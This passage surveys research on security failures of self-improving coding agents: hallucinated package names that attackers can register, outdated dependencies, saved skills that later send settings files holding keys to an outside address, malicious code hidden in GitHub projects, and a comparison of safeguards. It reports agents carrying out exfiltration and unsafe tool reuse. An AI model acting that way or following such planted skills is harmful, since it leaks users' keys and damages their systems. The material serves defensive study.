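A new tool often depends on outside packages, and some agents install these automatically. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that installing a package can run its code before anyone has tested the tool. In one case, an agent installed a package with a misspelled name. When asked later whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped.

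Models also invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on nearly 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Installing one of these would usually fail, but an attacker can register an invented name and publish harmful code under it. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one fake package could reach users of several models.

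Such attacks still seem rare. Within six months, people had registered only about 1% of the invented names, and Churilov found harmful code under one of them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted harmful packages.

Real packages can also cause problems if they are old. *YUL* (2026) found that coding agents chose an outdated version of a package in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. A saved tool can keep using that version long after the package's developers have fixed a security flaw in a newer one.

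Stored keys, such as those in BabyAGI's function database, increase the harm a tool can do, because it can use whatever the harness lets it reach. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent for a script that sends local settings files, which often contain keys, to a team address, and tells it to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the project's standard scripts. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the new settings file to that outside address. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

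#### "Your Agent May Misevolve"

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. Its test of generated tools had 25 cases, each built around a different security flaw, with two similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive into a folder. In the second, the agent might reuse that tool on an archive designed to write files outside the folder.

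Across eight models, the agent behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

Each model was tested on only 25 cases, and the best and worst differed by five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, which may have helped its score. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include an agent that writes new code for the second task. Such an agent might make the same mistakes, so the result shows that models write and use unsafe tools, but not that saving the tools made matters worse.

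Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would turn other people's code into tools. They hid harmful code in eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples. Six models each refused between 0.3% and 7.3% of the samples. An instruction to assess safety first raised the refusal rate to about 69% for the two models tested with it. All the samples were harmful, so the results don't show how often the instruction would make an agent reject safe projects.

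Tools written to improve safety can also have flaws. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), a model acting as judge found vulnerabilities in more than 20% of the new safety tools that DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote.

#### A later test of saved skills

Mao and colleagues made the comparison that the 2025 study lacked. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on the same model, with several methods of saving skills. Each agent worked through nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating groups of three. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only the skills it had saved.

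All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills. In 19, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15 it did something harmful there. Agents that saved no skills caused almost no harm on these final tasks.

Half of the earlier tasks were harmful, however, a far higher share than in ordinary office work. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. But even a few harmful tasks may be enough to raise the rate. In two combinations studied more closely, it was 16.0% with no harmful tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine.

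An agent can also pick up unsafe code from material it reads. *EVOMAL* (2026) identifies the weak point as the step where an agent writes and stores a new tool, because it can copy a harmful pattern into its library. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, says that a dangerous tool tends to stay in the library if it is useful, and calls this process irreversible. That is too strong for libraries with saved versions, since an earlier version can be restored if someone notices the problem.

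### Which safeguards help

Mao and colleagues compared several safeguards on OpenClaw. Their own safeguard, SafeEvolve, uses a model to look for unsafe steps in each new skill and delete them. It also tracks the harm each skill causes in use and retires those that cause too much. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries harder to preserve the useful steps. The table covers 150 harmless tasks in new sessions, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

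| Safeguard | Tasks with harmful behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 80 |
| The same process, checking only usefulness | 12 | 108 |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 89 |
| SecureClaw | 7 | 90 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 | 78 |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 61 |

The agent caused harm on the fewest tasks with SafeEvolve, but only one fewer than with SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules. It completed 29 more tasks with SecureClaw. Checking skills only for usefulness also removed most of the harm. On these results, almost any regular check of the library is much better than none, and the choice of check depends on how much useful work an office will give up for less harm.

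Different safeguards address different failures:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A bad package or tool damages the computer | Harmful skills carried from one sandbox to the next | Harm carried over in Mao's test despite a new container for every task |
| Limited access | A misled agent leaks keys or changes other work | Misuse of the access a tool needs | Sound reasoning, but no measurement |
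| Labelled cases | Wrong answers | Cases nobody labelled, and most security flaws | 42 of 44 Amazon tools correct on every held-out case |
| Automatic safety review | Unsafe code or instructions enter the library | Flaws the reviewing model doesn't recognise | Harmful tasks fell from 32 to between 6 and 8 with SafeEvolve |
| Human approval | Bad lessons become permanent | Unsafe steps that look normal | No measurement by Warp or OpenClaw |
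| Versions and logs | A tool fails after its data change | Wrong values that follow the usual pattern | Exposed three data faults at Amazon |
| Rollback | A bad edit stays in the library | Harm already done | Available in all three systems, but no measurement |

Warp's code reviewer, for example, has limited access. It can read proposed changes but can't post comments itself. It writes its review to a file, and ordinary software turns the file into comments, so a malicious instruction hidden in the code can't make the agent delete someone's work. OpenClaw doesn't save skills that contain keys, but a saved skill could still include instructions to read a key from another file.

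Human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In Mao and colleagues' test, a model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and many combinations averaged about 4 out of 5. A person who approves 40 skills a month could easily miss a line that sends a settings file to a plausible address.

Hermes records each change to a skill and can reverse a single one, which is useful when a bad edit turns up among many good ones. But rollback can't undo actions the agent has already taken. If an invoice agent had paid the wrong supplier or sent out a key, the office would still have to contact the bank or replace the key.
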